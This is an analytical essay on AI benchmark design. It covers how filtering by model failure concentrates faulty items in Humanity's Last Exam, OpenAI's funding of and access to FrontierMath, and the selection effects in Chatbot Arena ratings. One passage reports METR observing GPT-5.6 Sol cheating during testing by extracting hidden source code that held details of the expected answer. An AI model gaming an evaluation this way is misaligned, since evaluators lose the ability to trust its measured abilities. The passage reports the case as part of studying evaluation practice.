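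A model usually fails an item whose official answer is wrong, even if it knows the subject well. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate items have wrong official answers, and a model solves 90% of the other 980. It fails 98 of those and, if it never gives a wrong official answer by chance, all 20 faulty items. A test that keeps only the failed items then has 118 items, and 17% of them are faulty, compared with 2% of the candidates.

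Better filter models make this worse. With a share $f$ of faulty candidates and a success rate $s$ on the sound ones, the share of faulty items in the filtered test is

$$\frac{f}{f+(1-f)(1-s)}$$

In the example, 4% of the remaining test items would be faulty if the filter model solved half of the sound items, and 67% would be faulty if it solved 99% of them.

Five people labelled each test item in MNLI and SNLI. Phang and colleagues found that the stronger the filter model was, the less these labellers had agreed about the items that remained. They had agreed much more about the items that the filter removed in its first round. The remaining items could be mislabelled, ambiguous or just hard.

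### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known filtered benchmark is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions on many academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, created it and described it in the Nature paper *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

Anyone submitting a question to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first had to try it on several leading models. A question with an exact answer qualified only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could qualify even if one model solved it, which makes sense because if five models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right 67% of the time. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check, and expert reviewers then chose among them.

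OpenAI's o1 had the best score at release, 8%. Its score was bound to be low because it was one of the models used to filter the questions. Phan and colleagues caution that small changes in scores near zero aren't strong evidence of progress, partly because a model that failed a question once may get it right on another attempt.

Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. The research company FutureHouse later checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it found that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, judging by published research. Phan and colleagues responded with their own checks, which put the rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% in one review and about 18% in another that covered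 biology, chemistry and health. The second rate would be 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, so part of the difference from FutureHouse's figure comes from the standard used to flag questions.

Filtering could produce error rates like these even if the submissions were fairly accurate. Suppose the 70,000 attempts were all different questions and 3% of them had wrong answers. If the models failed all 2,100 of those, the faulty questions would make up 16% of the 13,000 that passed the filter. This is a rough illustration, because people could revise a question and try again, and the reviewers presumably removed some of the faulty ones.

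FutureHouse also thinks the incentive to defeat the models encouraged trick questions. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer is oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only a few atoms of it have ever been made, that it would probably be a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases don't include it.

### Correcting the answers

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba examined the whole exam for *HLE-Verified* (2026). They accepted 668 questions unchanged and revised 1,143. They couldn't settle the remaining 689, often because this would have required specialist knowledge or unstated assumptions. Some revisions changed only the written solution, which doesn't count towards a model's score.

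One of the questions concerns a technique for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. It asks what share of the draft is accepted if the two models are the same. In theory the answer is exactly 1, but the official answer was "less than 1" because of small rounding differences in the hardware. A model that gave the textbook answer would have been marked wrong, and the filter favored questions that models got wrong.

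The table gives the scores of four models on the text-only questions, before and after the corrections.

| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Corrected questions, before | Corrected questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |

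The corrected questions in the table are those where the question itself or its answer was changed. Gemini 3 Pro gained 30 points on these and 8 points overall, so they must make up about a quarter of the text-only exam. That share is higher than the 15.4% figure from Phan and colleagues, but it includes questions that needed only a clearer statement or better notation.

The gains may be somewhat too large. Zhai and colleagues had AI models attempt every question eight times and gave the results to the reviewers as evidence. The reviewers therefore probably scrutinized official answers more closely when the models disagreed with them. Human experts made the final decisions, but they were more likely to notice errors that had lowered the models' scores than errors that had raised them.

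The exam's makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it among the nine tests in the firm's Intelligence Index. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond when the firm tested it in October 2026. We can't measure progress by comparing this score with o1's 8%, because removing faulty questions raises scores even if models stay the same.

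### How much of the rise comes from selection?

Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which is 66 points above o1's score at release. The way the makers chose the questions could explain part of that difference, but not most of it.

Luck explains very little of the rise. The 8% came from new attempts after the filtering, so it already includes questions that o1 had failed by bad luck the first time.

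Later models also have the advantage of not having been used to filter the questions. If this mattered a lot, other models from around the exam's release that weren't used as filters should have done much better than o1. DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, too late to have been a filter model, yet Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) lists its score on the text-only questions as only 8.6%. The best model on that leaderboard in April 2025 scored 18.6%. Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, scored 40% on the text-only questions before any corrections. Neither Gemini 3 Pro nor DeepSeek-R1 was used to filter the questions, so the gap of more than 30 points between them must have some other cause.

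Bowman and Dahl's fear that newer models might make different mistakes rather than fewer is very unlikely to apply here, since the best recent models also score far above o1 on another test, GPQA Diamond. The exam alone can't rule this out, because it excludes the questions that the filter models could solve, and newer models could have become worse at those.

Tools probably account for some of the rise. A model that can run code makes fewer calculation errors, and one that can search the web can look up obscure facts. It might also find the exam's published answers unless the tester blocks them. None of the scores above shows how much tools help Claude Fable 5.2.

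Faulty questions have the opposite effect, because they lower the scores of strong models. The four models in the table got between 8% and 20% on the questions that needed correcting. A model that solved 20% of these and every other text-only question would score about 79%. So if Anthropic used the uncorrected questions, 74.2% may be close to the highest score anyone could reach honestly.

Better models are therefore the main reason for the rise, but selection strongly affects how many points a given improvement adds to the score. We can calculate this effect with the logistic model from item response theory, again with a slope of 3 and items spread evenly from difficulty −4 to 4. Suppose a model with ability 0 attempts each item once, and the benchmark keeps only the items it fails.

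| Items in the test | Ability 0 | Ability 2 | Ability 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| Only those the first model failed | 8% | 50% | 94% |

The same improvement, from ability 0 to ability 4, raises the score by 47 points on the full test and 86 on the filtered one. The filter removes half the items, nearly all of them easy, so each remaining hard item counts for twice as much.

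The effect may be even larger on Humanity's Last Exam, because its filter rejected more than half of the attempts. Suppose again that the 70,000 attempts were all different questions, and that the final exam is typical of the 13,000 that passed. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% on the final exam, so it would have scored at most 83% on all 70,000, even if it had solved every rejected question. A model that solved every rejected question and 74% of the rest would score 95%. The same progress could therefore appear as a rise from 83% to 95% on all the questions, or from 8% to 74% on the final exam.

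Both pairs of scores can be accurate. The second pair measures progress on questions that leading models couldn't answer in 2024. Neither 8% nor 74% estimates what share of experts' questions an AI model can answer, although people often read the scores that way.

### Comparing people with models

Filtering also makes it unfair to compare AI models with people. Suppose a person and a model each solve 80% of 1,000 candidate questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. The 200 questions the model fails become the benchmark. The person can solve 160 of these, or 80%, while the model scores zero. The person looks far better on the benchmark, even though they did equally well on the full set of candidates.

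In practice, people and models fail some of the same questions, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Filtering the questions with one model and comparing people with another doesn't fully remove it either, because a strong filter also lowers other models' scores, as the experiments with 18 models showed. For a fair comparison, people and models have to attempt the same questions, and the benchmark's makers have to choose those questions before seeing either set of results.

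The writer of each question in Humanity's Last Exam presumably knows its answer, but no single expert knows all the subjects. A score of 100% for "human experts" would therefore be that of a large group in which each person answers only the questions they wrote.

A benchmark of easy questions can have the same bias. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected elementary tasks, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They chose tasks that people find easy and on which a model's failure looks absurd. The benchmark is useful for studying such failures, but it can't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

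### The case for filtering

Unfiltered tests waste a lot of effort once models are good. Bowman and Dahl compare an improvement from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Both remove 5% of a model's errors, but detecting the second takes about 100 times as many items. A benchmark maker with money for 1,000 expert questions therefore has good reason to leave out those that every model can answer. Filtering also saves reviewers' time. For Humanity's Last Exam, it left experts with about 13,000 questions to consider instead of up to 70,000.

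Bowman and Dahl accept that filtering can remove items that are easy only because of an accidental clue, such as a word that appears mostly in wrong answers, but they argue that failure by current models is neither necessary nor sufficient to make an item useful. They prefer ordinary benchmarks with harder and better checked items, perhaps combined with occasional contests that measure, for each model, how hard it is to find valid items it fails. Every model in such a contest faces items aimed at its own weaknesses, so no model is put at a disadvantage by being the only one used as a filter.

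A milder filter avoids some of the problems. MMLU-Pro, a harder 2024 successor to MMLU, removed a question only if more than four of eight small models answered it correctly. This took out the easiest questions and kept many of moderate difficulty. None of the eight was a leading model, so the filter didn't target any top-ranked model's mistakes.

Kelly and colleagues used an even milder filter. They had five models try each candidate task four times, and kept the task if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. A task that models complete on 98% of attempts would still have a 33% chance of being kept. So it isn't surprising that the five best models succeed on 96% to 98% of single attempts at the finished benchmark. These results aren't directly comparable with those from the filtering, because Kelly and colleagues added variations of the original tasks and also tested other models.

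The benchmark still separates these models because it also measures consistency. Tasks come in groups of four related versions, and under the strictest rule a model must solve all four repeatedly. The five best models score between 80.5% and 92.4% under this rule, with an average of 85.8%.

To reduce the problems that filtering causes, Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not judging a benchmark's difficulty by the score of the model used to filter it. They also suggest filtering with a combination of different models, although this costs more and would still favour items on which people disagree.

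Benchmark makers could also keep a random sample of the items they reject. In the example with 1,000 candidates, the filter removed 250 items that the model can solve half the time. If the maker put back a random 25 of these and counted each one ten times, the model's expected score would be 25%, the same as on the full set. The maker could publish this score next to the filtered one, and the benchmark would need only 25 more items.

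## Who pays for benchmarks, and what does the money change?

Harder benchmarks usually cost more to make, because fewer people can write the items, check the answers or serve as a human baseline. The table compares four examples, but their totals cover different kinds of expense, so only the large differences mean much.

| Benchmark | What the money covers | Total | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | The whole benchmark of 448 questions | About $100,000 | About $220 |
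| Humanity's Last Exam | Prizes only, for 2,500 questions | $500,000 | $200 |
| FrontierMath | 300 mathematics problems (outside estimate) | $190,000 to $1.1 million | $600 to $3,800 |
| 50 new 32-hour tasks for METR | Timing two people on each task | Over $1 million | Over $20,000 |

The FrontierMath row adapts a reader's cost estimate from the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post by one of Epoch AI's contractors. The reader assumed about 1,000 problems and estimated $400,000 to $2 million, based on Epoch AI's job advertisements, which offered $300 to $1,000 per problem and $200,000 a year for a project leader. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, so the table uses the same method to give lower figures.

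The METR row covers 3,200 hours of specialists' time, but the total could be much higher, because the row counts only successful attempts and about half failed in METR's first study. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, getting 100 successful timings would take about 6,200 hours. Designing the tasks would take additional time.

### Who the payers are

Several kinds of organisation pay for benchmarks, and they want to learn different things. Many of the examples below come from *Funders*, Epoch AI's list of its donors and clients.

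| Payer | Examples | What the payer wants to know |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Google DeepMind and xAI had Epoch AI evaluate models in 2025. | Whether a new model or training method is better, and how it compares with rivals |
| Data vendors | Scale AI helped create Humanity's Last Exam. | What models still get wrong, since AI companies buy expert data to fix it |
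| Philanthropic funders | Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026. Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems. | How fast AI is advancing, and what risks and benefits to expect |
| Governments | DARPA ran the speech-to-text benchmark of 1987. The EU's AI Office and a UK ministry have consulted Epoch AI. | Which research to fund and which models to regulate |
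| Universities | Academic researchers led the work on GPQA and OSWorld. | What models can't do yet, and why |

Investors also fund benchmarks. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for FrontierMath's pilot, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment fund focused on AI, gave Epoch AI $200,000 in January 2025 to try out another benchmark. Epoch AI itself has a financial interest, since it keeps part of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks.

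The conditions attached to the money may matter as much as its source. Coefficient Giving, a US grant-maker, has given Epoch AI about $47.8 million since June 2022. It set aside only $70,000 of this for a specific benchmark, to improve FrontierMath, and gave most of the rest as general support, which lets Epoch AI choose what to work on. Contracts with companies are usually for a specific product. Epoch AI's list doesn't include prices for these contracts, so we can't compare how much income comes from each source.

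### What OpenAI bought

After Friedman's pilot, Epoch AI approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical advice. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch AI may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. OpenAI later ordered a harder set, which became Tier 4.

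The contract also required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing the funding publicly. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, and received it shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of 25%. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released that day, acknowledged OpenAI's support but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers. In November, a news article had reported that the problems were unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them.

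The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to discuss the problems by email, to prevent leaks. Many didn't know that an AI company would receive the problems. The contractor's post made this public in January 2025. According to AiNews, Stanford doctoral student Carina Hong said that six contributors would have reconsidered taking part if they had known about OpenAI's access. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the episode the "collapse" of the benchmark.

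Fortune (2025) reported an apology from Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, who said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. That explains only part of the nondisclosure, because Epoch AI's own statement says the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, later admitted in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that Epoch AI had told only those who asked.

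Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems so it could check such claims, but this set wasn't finished when the dispute began. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the 25% score was genuine but said he couldn't vouch for it until an independent test was complete.

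The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, took the gap between this and the earlier score as a reason to examine benchmark claims closely. Several other things had changed between the tests, so the gap isn't good evidence that the first model had seen the answers. Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports Epoch AI's point that the two tests may have used different sets of problems, one with 180 and the other with 290. ARC Prize said that the released models used less computation than the earlier version it had tested on its own puzzles.

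### Did early access raise OpenAI's scores?

A company with access to a benchmark could train a model on the solutions, or it could test many experimental models on the problems and keep the training methods that worked best. Some readers of the contractor's post thought frequent testing was more valuable, because a score for a finished model comes too late to influence how the company builds it.

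Held-out problems are a good way to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the problems OpenAI had solutions to with the model's results on the rest.

| Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI has the solutions | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

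The model did better on the problems with available solutions in the lower tiers but worse on them in Tier 4, though neither difference is statistically significant. GPT-5 Pro, an older model, also did worse on them in Tier 4. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, and five of those were among the 20 held out.

This is some evidence against heavy training on the answers, but the test could easily miss a smaller effect. On Tiers 1–3, a 95% confidence interval for the advantage runs from about −5 to +25 percentage points. OpenAI also has all the questions in those tiers, including the 53 whose solutions it lacks, so the comparison can't detect a benefit from practising on the questions. It has neither the questions nor the solutions for the held-out problems in Tier 4.

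Comparing scores on the held-out problems with scores on the others also can't show whether OpenAI used the benchmark to choose its training methods, because a better method should raise both. If OpenAI did use it this way, the improvement in mathematics would be real, but the company would have had a tool that its rivals lacked. Outsiders have to rely on McAleese's denial that this happened, which covers only o1 and o3.

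A company can do well without such access. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that Google's model set records of 29% on Tiers 1–3 and 10% on Tier 4, although Google could see only the twelve public sample problems. OpenAI's privileged access is well documented, but the published results don't show that it raised OpenAI's scores. Sevilla acknowledged that it did make people trust those scores less.

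Some contributors, who may have hoped to help outsiders notice dangerous progress, had a different objection, which was that a hard benchmark can also speed up progress by giving a company a number to improve. One reader who shared this worry thought Epoch AI had betrayed contributors' trust. Another expected the benefit of informing the public to outweigh any acceleration. The two disagreed mainly about how much a few months of extra warning are worth.

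### Did OpenAI's money decide the subject or the difficulty?

OpenAI's funding helped FrontierMath grow from a pilot to 300 problems, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have chosen the subject, since Friedman's pilot already covered mathematics. Funders' influence on which benchmarks get built is hard to observe, because a proposal that no funder likes never produces scores. FrontierMath is consistent with such influence but is only weak evidence of it.

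A company might also prefer a test that its next model is about to start passing, because such a test will show the largest gains. There is little sign that such a preference shaped FrontierMath. An adviser on the pilot recalls recommending research-level problems when the project was still aimed at mathematical olympiad level, so the push for greater difficulty seems to have come before OpenAI's involvement. OpenAI then paid for a still harder set, Tier 4, which gave the company a new target but also kept the benchmark useful for comparing everyone's models.

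### Are expert-written items the bottleneck?

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that the problem goes beyond any single contract. In their view, only very hard items still distinguish the best models from one another, few people can write them, and whoever controls those items can shape what the public believes about AI progress.

They express a benchmark's validity, meaning how well it separates frontier models, as

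$$B=\sum_j w_j\,\phi(b_j-\theta)\,(1-z_j)$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$, $b_j$ is its difficulty and $\theta$ is the ability of the frontier models. The function $\phi$ is largest when difficulty and ability are equal. The exposure $z_j$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher if developers have seen the item or trained for it. Random error in the scores is proportional to $1/B$, so scores become less precise as validity falls.

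The logistic model from item response theory shows roughly how quickly items lose their value. With a slope of 3, an item one unit easier than the best AI model's ability provides about 18% as much information as an item at that level, and an item two units easier provides 1%. A benchmark therefore needs new items near the frontier to stay useful. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of each new item rises at an increasing rate with difficulty.

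They also expect benchmark makers to invest too little, because researchers, regulators and customers all benefit from a good test without paying for it. Suppose a benchmark's value to society grows with the square root of the money spent on it. A maker who receives 30% of that value as income would earn the most profit by spending only 9% of the amount best for society.

Finally, companies have a reason to influence which items a benchmark includes. They can do this without changing any scores, by supporting tests of skills their own models are good at. The incentive grows as customers and regulators rely more on the results.

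The argument about information follows from standard statistics, but the claim about scarce experts needs evidence. Esposito and Zhang use pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. The data come from micro1, which supplies expert evaluators and would benefit if people thought such experts were scarce. On average, these professionals earned 15% to 25% more per hour through micro1 than in their main jobs. The premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after allowing for field, credentials and experience.

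For someone who earns $100 an hour in their main job, that difference is worth $28 an hour. This is far too small to explain a rise from $220 per item for GPQA to over $20,000 for a 32-hour METR task. Costs rose mainly because the tasks take much longer. The data may understate how scarce the best experts are, because some would never work through such a platform. The data also cover training and evaluation work in general, so they don't directly measure the cost of a usable benchmark item.

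Items can also be hard for AI without taking rare expertise to write, as ARC-AGI's puzzles and the IKEA test show. Other hard items already exist, such as the open problems that Adamczewski and Bloom used, which needed no answer key. But OpenAI solved many of those problems in a single release of proofs in October 2026, so this supply may not last.

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath's problems, but Epoch AI announced in May 2026, in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After people had checked the problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Very hard items are clearly difficult to get right, as Esposito and Zhang would expect. But AI helped to find the mistakes, so making hard items may come to depend less on experts' time.

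The people who build benchmarks are less worried about money. In the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski agrees that costs will keep rising but thinks the value of the answers may rise too. He says that if every other benchmark were saturated, the team with the only test that still worked would have something extremely valuable. Burnham suggests measuring spending on benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue, which makes a few million dollars look very small. The public may still not see the results, because a company can spend the same money on tests that it keeps private.

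*The Benchmark Ceiling* explains convincingly why old items lose their value and why companies want influence, but it doesn't show that a shortage of elite experts is the main limit on new benchmarks.

### Would FrontierMath exist without OpenAI?

The best argument for letting AI companies fund benchmarks is that someone has to pay, and these companies often want hard tests before anyone else does. Epoch AI turned to OpenAI only after approaching several funders. The resulting benchmark became a common measure of mathematical ability, including for OpenAI's competitors. If Epoch AI had refused the contract, everyone might have been left with easier tests.

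Philanthropic money could probably have covered the cost of FrontierMath. In April 2024 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $4.1 million in general support, and by the outside estimate the benchmark would have used between 5% and 28% of that. But Epoch AI would have had to give up other work, and nobody then knew how widely people would use the benchmark. OpenAI's money may well have made FrontierMath larger and brought it out sooner. It's less clear why the project also needed secrecy. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* includes a reply in which Besiroglu says Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors.

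Esposito and Zhang would rather have publicly funded institutes maintain the hardest tests, with legal protection from the companies whose models they evaluate. This would prevent a company from buying early access to the answers. The institutes would still have to choose which subjects to test, and a government may care more about cybersecurity than, say, bookkeeping.

### Safeguards

Epoch AI now states on FrontierMath's web pages that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. It has also promised to tell all future contributors, before they start work, who is paying. Disclosure lets contributors refuse and lets readers treat a funder's scores with more caution, but the funder keeps its advantage.

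A written promise not to train on the items would be easier to enforce than a verbal one. One of FrontierMath's contributors doubted that even a written promise would help much, since outsiders can't easily check whether a company has kept it, and companies don't always notice what is in their training data.

Held-out problems provide such a check only if there are enough of them. To measure OpenAI's advantage on Tiers 1–3 to within about 10 points, Epoch AI would need roughly 160 held-out problems instead of 53, even if the set with available solutions stayed the same size. Testing a model that runs on its developer's computers also exposes the problems to the developer. Some companies offer services that they say keep no record of what customers send.

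Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the current items secret while publishing everything about how the benchmark is run, including who governs it, how its makers choose experts and when they retire old items. Epoch AI guarded FrontierMath's problems carefully but at first didn't reveal that a company with a stake in the scores owned them.

Independent ownership goes further than disclosure. Sevilla promised in June 2025 that Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks and give all AI companies access on equal terms. Epoch AI is the sole owner of FrontierMath: Open Problems and sells the solution-checking programs to anyone who wants them, which helps to pay the mathematicians. There is no answer key to leak, since nobody knows the solutions. But a buyer can test its models against the checking programs as often as it likes, and OpenAI was the only buyer when the benchmark launched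 in July 2026.

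## How do the tests labs run for themselves differ from public ones?

AI companies do much of their testing privately. OpenAI, for example, bought the checking programs for FrontierMath and can run its models against them without publishing any results. Companies use tests to advertise new models, but also to steer training, choose which products to sell and decide whether a model is safe to release. A different level of task difficulty suits each of these uses.

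| Use | What the company wants to know | Most useful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Steering training | Which tasks and methods improve the model | Tasks the model solves sometimes |
| Choosing products | Which version to sell, at what price and with which safeguards | Tasks like the customers' own, including easy ones |
| Advertising a release | Where the model beats its rivals and predecessors | Tasks that have only recently become solvable |
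| Judging safety | Whether the model could cause serious harm | Tasks harder than any the model is expected to solve |

Easy tasks can matter when a company chooses products. A customer who sends a million routine requests will see 10,000 failures if the model fails 1% of the time and 1,000 if it fails 0.1%. The makers of a public benchmark would probably drop such tasks as saturated, but a company has good reason to keep testing on them.

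A company can also want different scores for different products. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted security firms, responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while the general version, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5%. A high rate is useful in a tool for defenders but less safe in a product that anyone can use.

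Companies can also build tests from their customers' conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company now checks for forbidden content with examples modelled on difficult conversations from real use, because its earlier tests had become "relatively saturated". Outsiders can't easily build one because they don't have the conversations. Because OpenAI chose difficult cases, the failure rate doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use.

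### Why training needs tasks that a model solves sometimes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program marks the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. One common method, group relative policy optimization, has the model attempt each task several times and compares every attempt with the group's average. If attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ and the average reward is $\bar r$, the training signal from that attempt is

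$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25, so each success has a signal of +0.75 and each failure has a signal of −0.25. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and every signal is 0. The model then learns nothing from the task, although the company has paid for eight attempts.

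If the model solves the task with probability $p$ on each of $k$ independent attempts, the chance of a useful mixture of successes and failures is

$$1-p^k-(1-p)^k$$

| Chance of success per attempt | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mixture in 8 attempts | 0.8% | 8% | 57% | 99% | 57% | 8% |
| Chance of a mixture in 64 attempts | 6% | 47% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 47% |

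More attempts make hard tasks more useful, but 64 attempts cost eight times as much as eight. A company can also give partial credit, such as for each software test a program passes, so that failed attempts earn different rewards.

Training tasks become less useful as the AI model improves. In the logistic model with a slope of 3, a task that the AI solves half the time produces both successes and failures in 99% of groups of eight attempts. That share falls to 32% after the AI's ability rises by one unit, and to 2% after two. The company then needs harder tasks, as a benchmark maker does.

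Tasks that a model solves about half the time are also the best for measuring it. In the logistic model, the information a task gives about ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, and so is the average squared training signal, where $p$ is the chance of success. A public benchmark that measures current models well is therefore also a good guide to what a company could train on next. This probably helps explain why scores often rise quickly once models can solve a few percent of a benchmark. Training that reinforces successes has none to work with when a model never solves a task.

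### When training tasks resemble a test

A training environment consists of tasks, the software in which the model works on them, and a program that marks the results. AI companies build some environments themselves and buy others from data vendors. Programming is an obvious field for vendors because software tests can mark the work automatically.

A purchased task can closely resemble a benchmark item without copying it. An item in SWE-bench, for example, consists of a software project, a description of a bug and tests that check the repair. A vendor could build thousands of tasks in the same form from other projects. Training on them would make a model better at this kind of repair, so its scores would rise even on held-out items, and a search for leaked items would find nothing. But the scores would then be weaker evidence of the model's ability at other programming work.

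An experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) suggests how large this effect can be. The researchers trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

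LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items judged by an AI model, so the gain in this experiment doesn't show how far a company could raise its rating from human voters. That is a fair objection to applying the figure to the leaderboard. The experiment also used ordinary training on examples, not reinforcement learning. It still shows that training on similar material can double a test score with little benefit elsewhere.

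Some companies have much more Arena data than others. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about 20% of the total, while 83 open-weights models together received 30%.

Automatic marking can also reward cheating, because the marking program may count it as a success. METR (2026) observed GPT-5.6 Sol cheating during testing. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure, and at more than 270 hours when it counted as success. The higher estimate is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

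### Publishing the best result

A company that runs many tests in private can choose which results to publish. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and each model wins ten of the same 20 tests. If each company publishes only the ten tests its model won, both announcements will be accurate, but each will show that company's model ahead on every test.

Companies can also test several versions of a model and publish the score of the best one. Singh and colleagues studied this on Chatbot Arena, using records of about two million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they also collected comparisons from the website in early 2025. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and ten from Google, but none from academic labs. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers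 work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

They then tried the practice by submitting two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a company that can discard the lower score also benefits from noise. If the ratings of $N$ identical copies vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best rating will on average exceed the true one by

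$$c_N\,\sigma,\qquad c_2\approx0.56,\quad c_{10}\approx1.54,\quad c_{27}\approx2.0,\quad c_{50}\approx2.25$$

The margins in the experiment suggest that $\sigma$ was about 11 points. With that much noise, the better of two copies would gain about 6 points by luck, and the best of 27 would gain about 22.

LMArena disagrees with Singh and colleagues about how large the effect is in practice. Their paper's simulation supposedly showed a gain of 100 points from testing ten versions, but elsewhere the paper gives 50 points from testing 20. These can't both come from the same spread of ratings, because the best of 20 should gain more than the best of ten. LMArena says Singh and colleagues chose the spread arbitrarily. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would imply a spread ($\sigma$) of about 5 points.

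LMArena's estimate is more believable as a measure of pure luck. LMArena also argues that the bias disappears as new users vote. If the winning version receives as many new votes as it had during testing, about half of its lucky gain should remain, and further votes will reduce it.

But new votes don't remove real differences between versions. If Meta tests 27 versions and releases the one voters like best, that version may keep its lead indefinitely. LMArena considers this a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. It probably is a benefit for users who want what Arena voters want. But when one company's best of 27 versions is compared with another's only version, the result depends partly on how many versions each company tested.

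A model's rating is useful to customers only if they can get the version that was rated. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Maverick model reached second place on the Arena in April 2025, which surprised users because they didn't find it that good. Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", from the one users had.

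Singh and colleagues want the Arena to limit how many model versions a company can test at once, and to publish every score permanently. LMArena says that its testing rules have been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit several versions if there is capacity. If a company has tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark ratings as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. That would reduce the effect of luck, but readers still wouldn't see the scores of the versions companies discarded.

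A model may be strong in an area where its developer has published no results. The developer of GLM-5.2, an open-weights model, published no results on cybersecurity benchmarks. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, examined the model and found that it probably had the strongest cybersecurity skills of any open-weights model at its release.

### Safety tests that ran out

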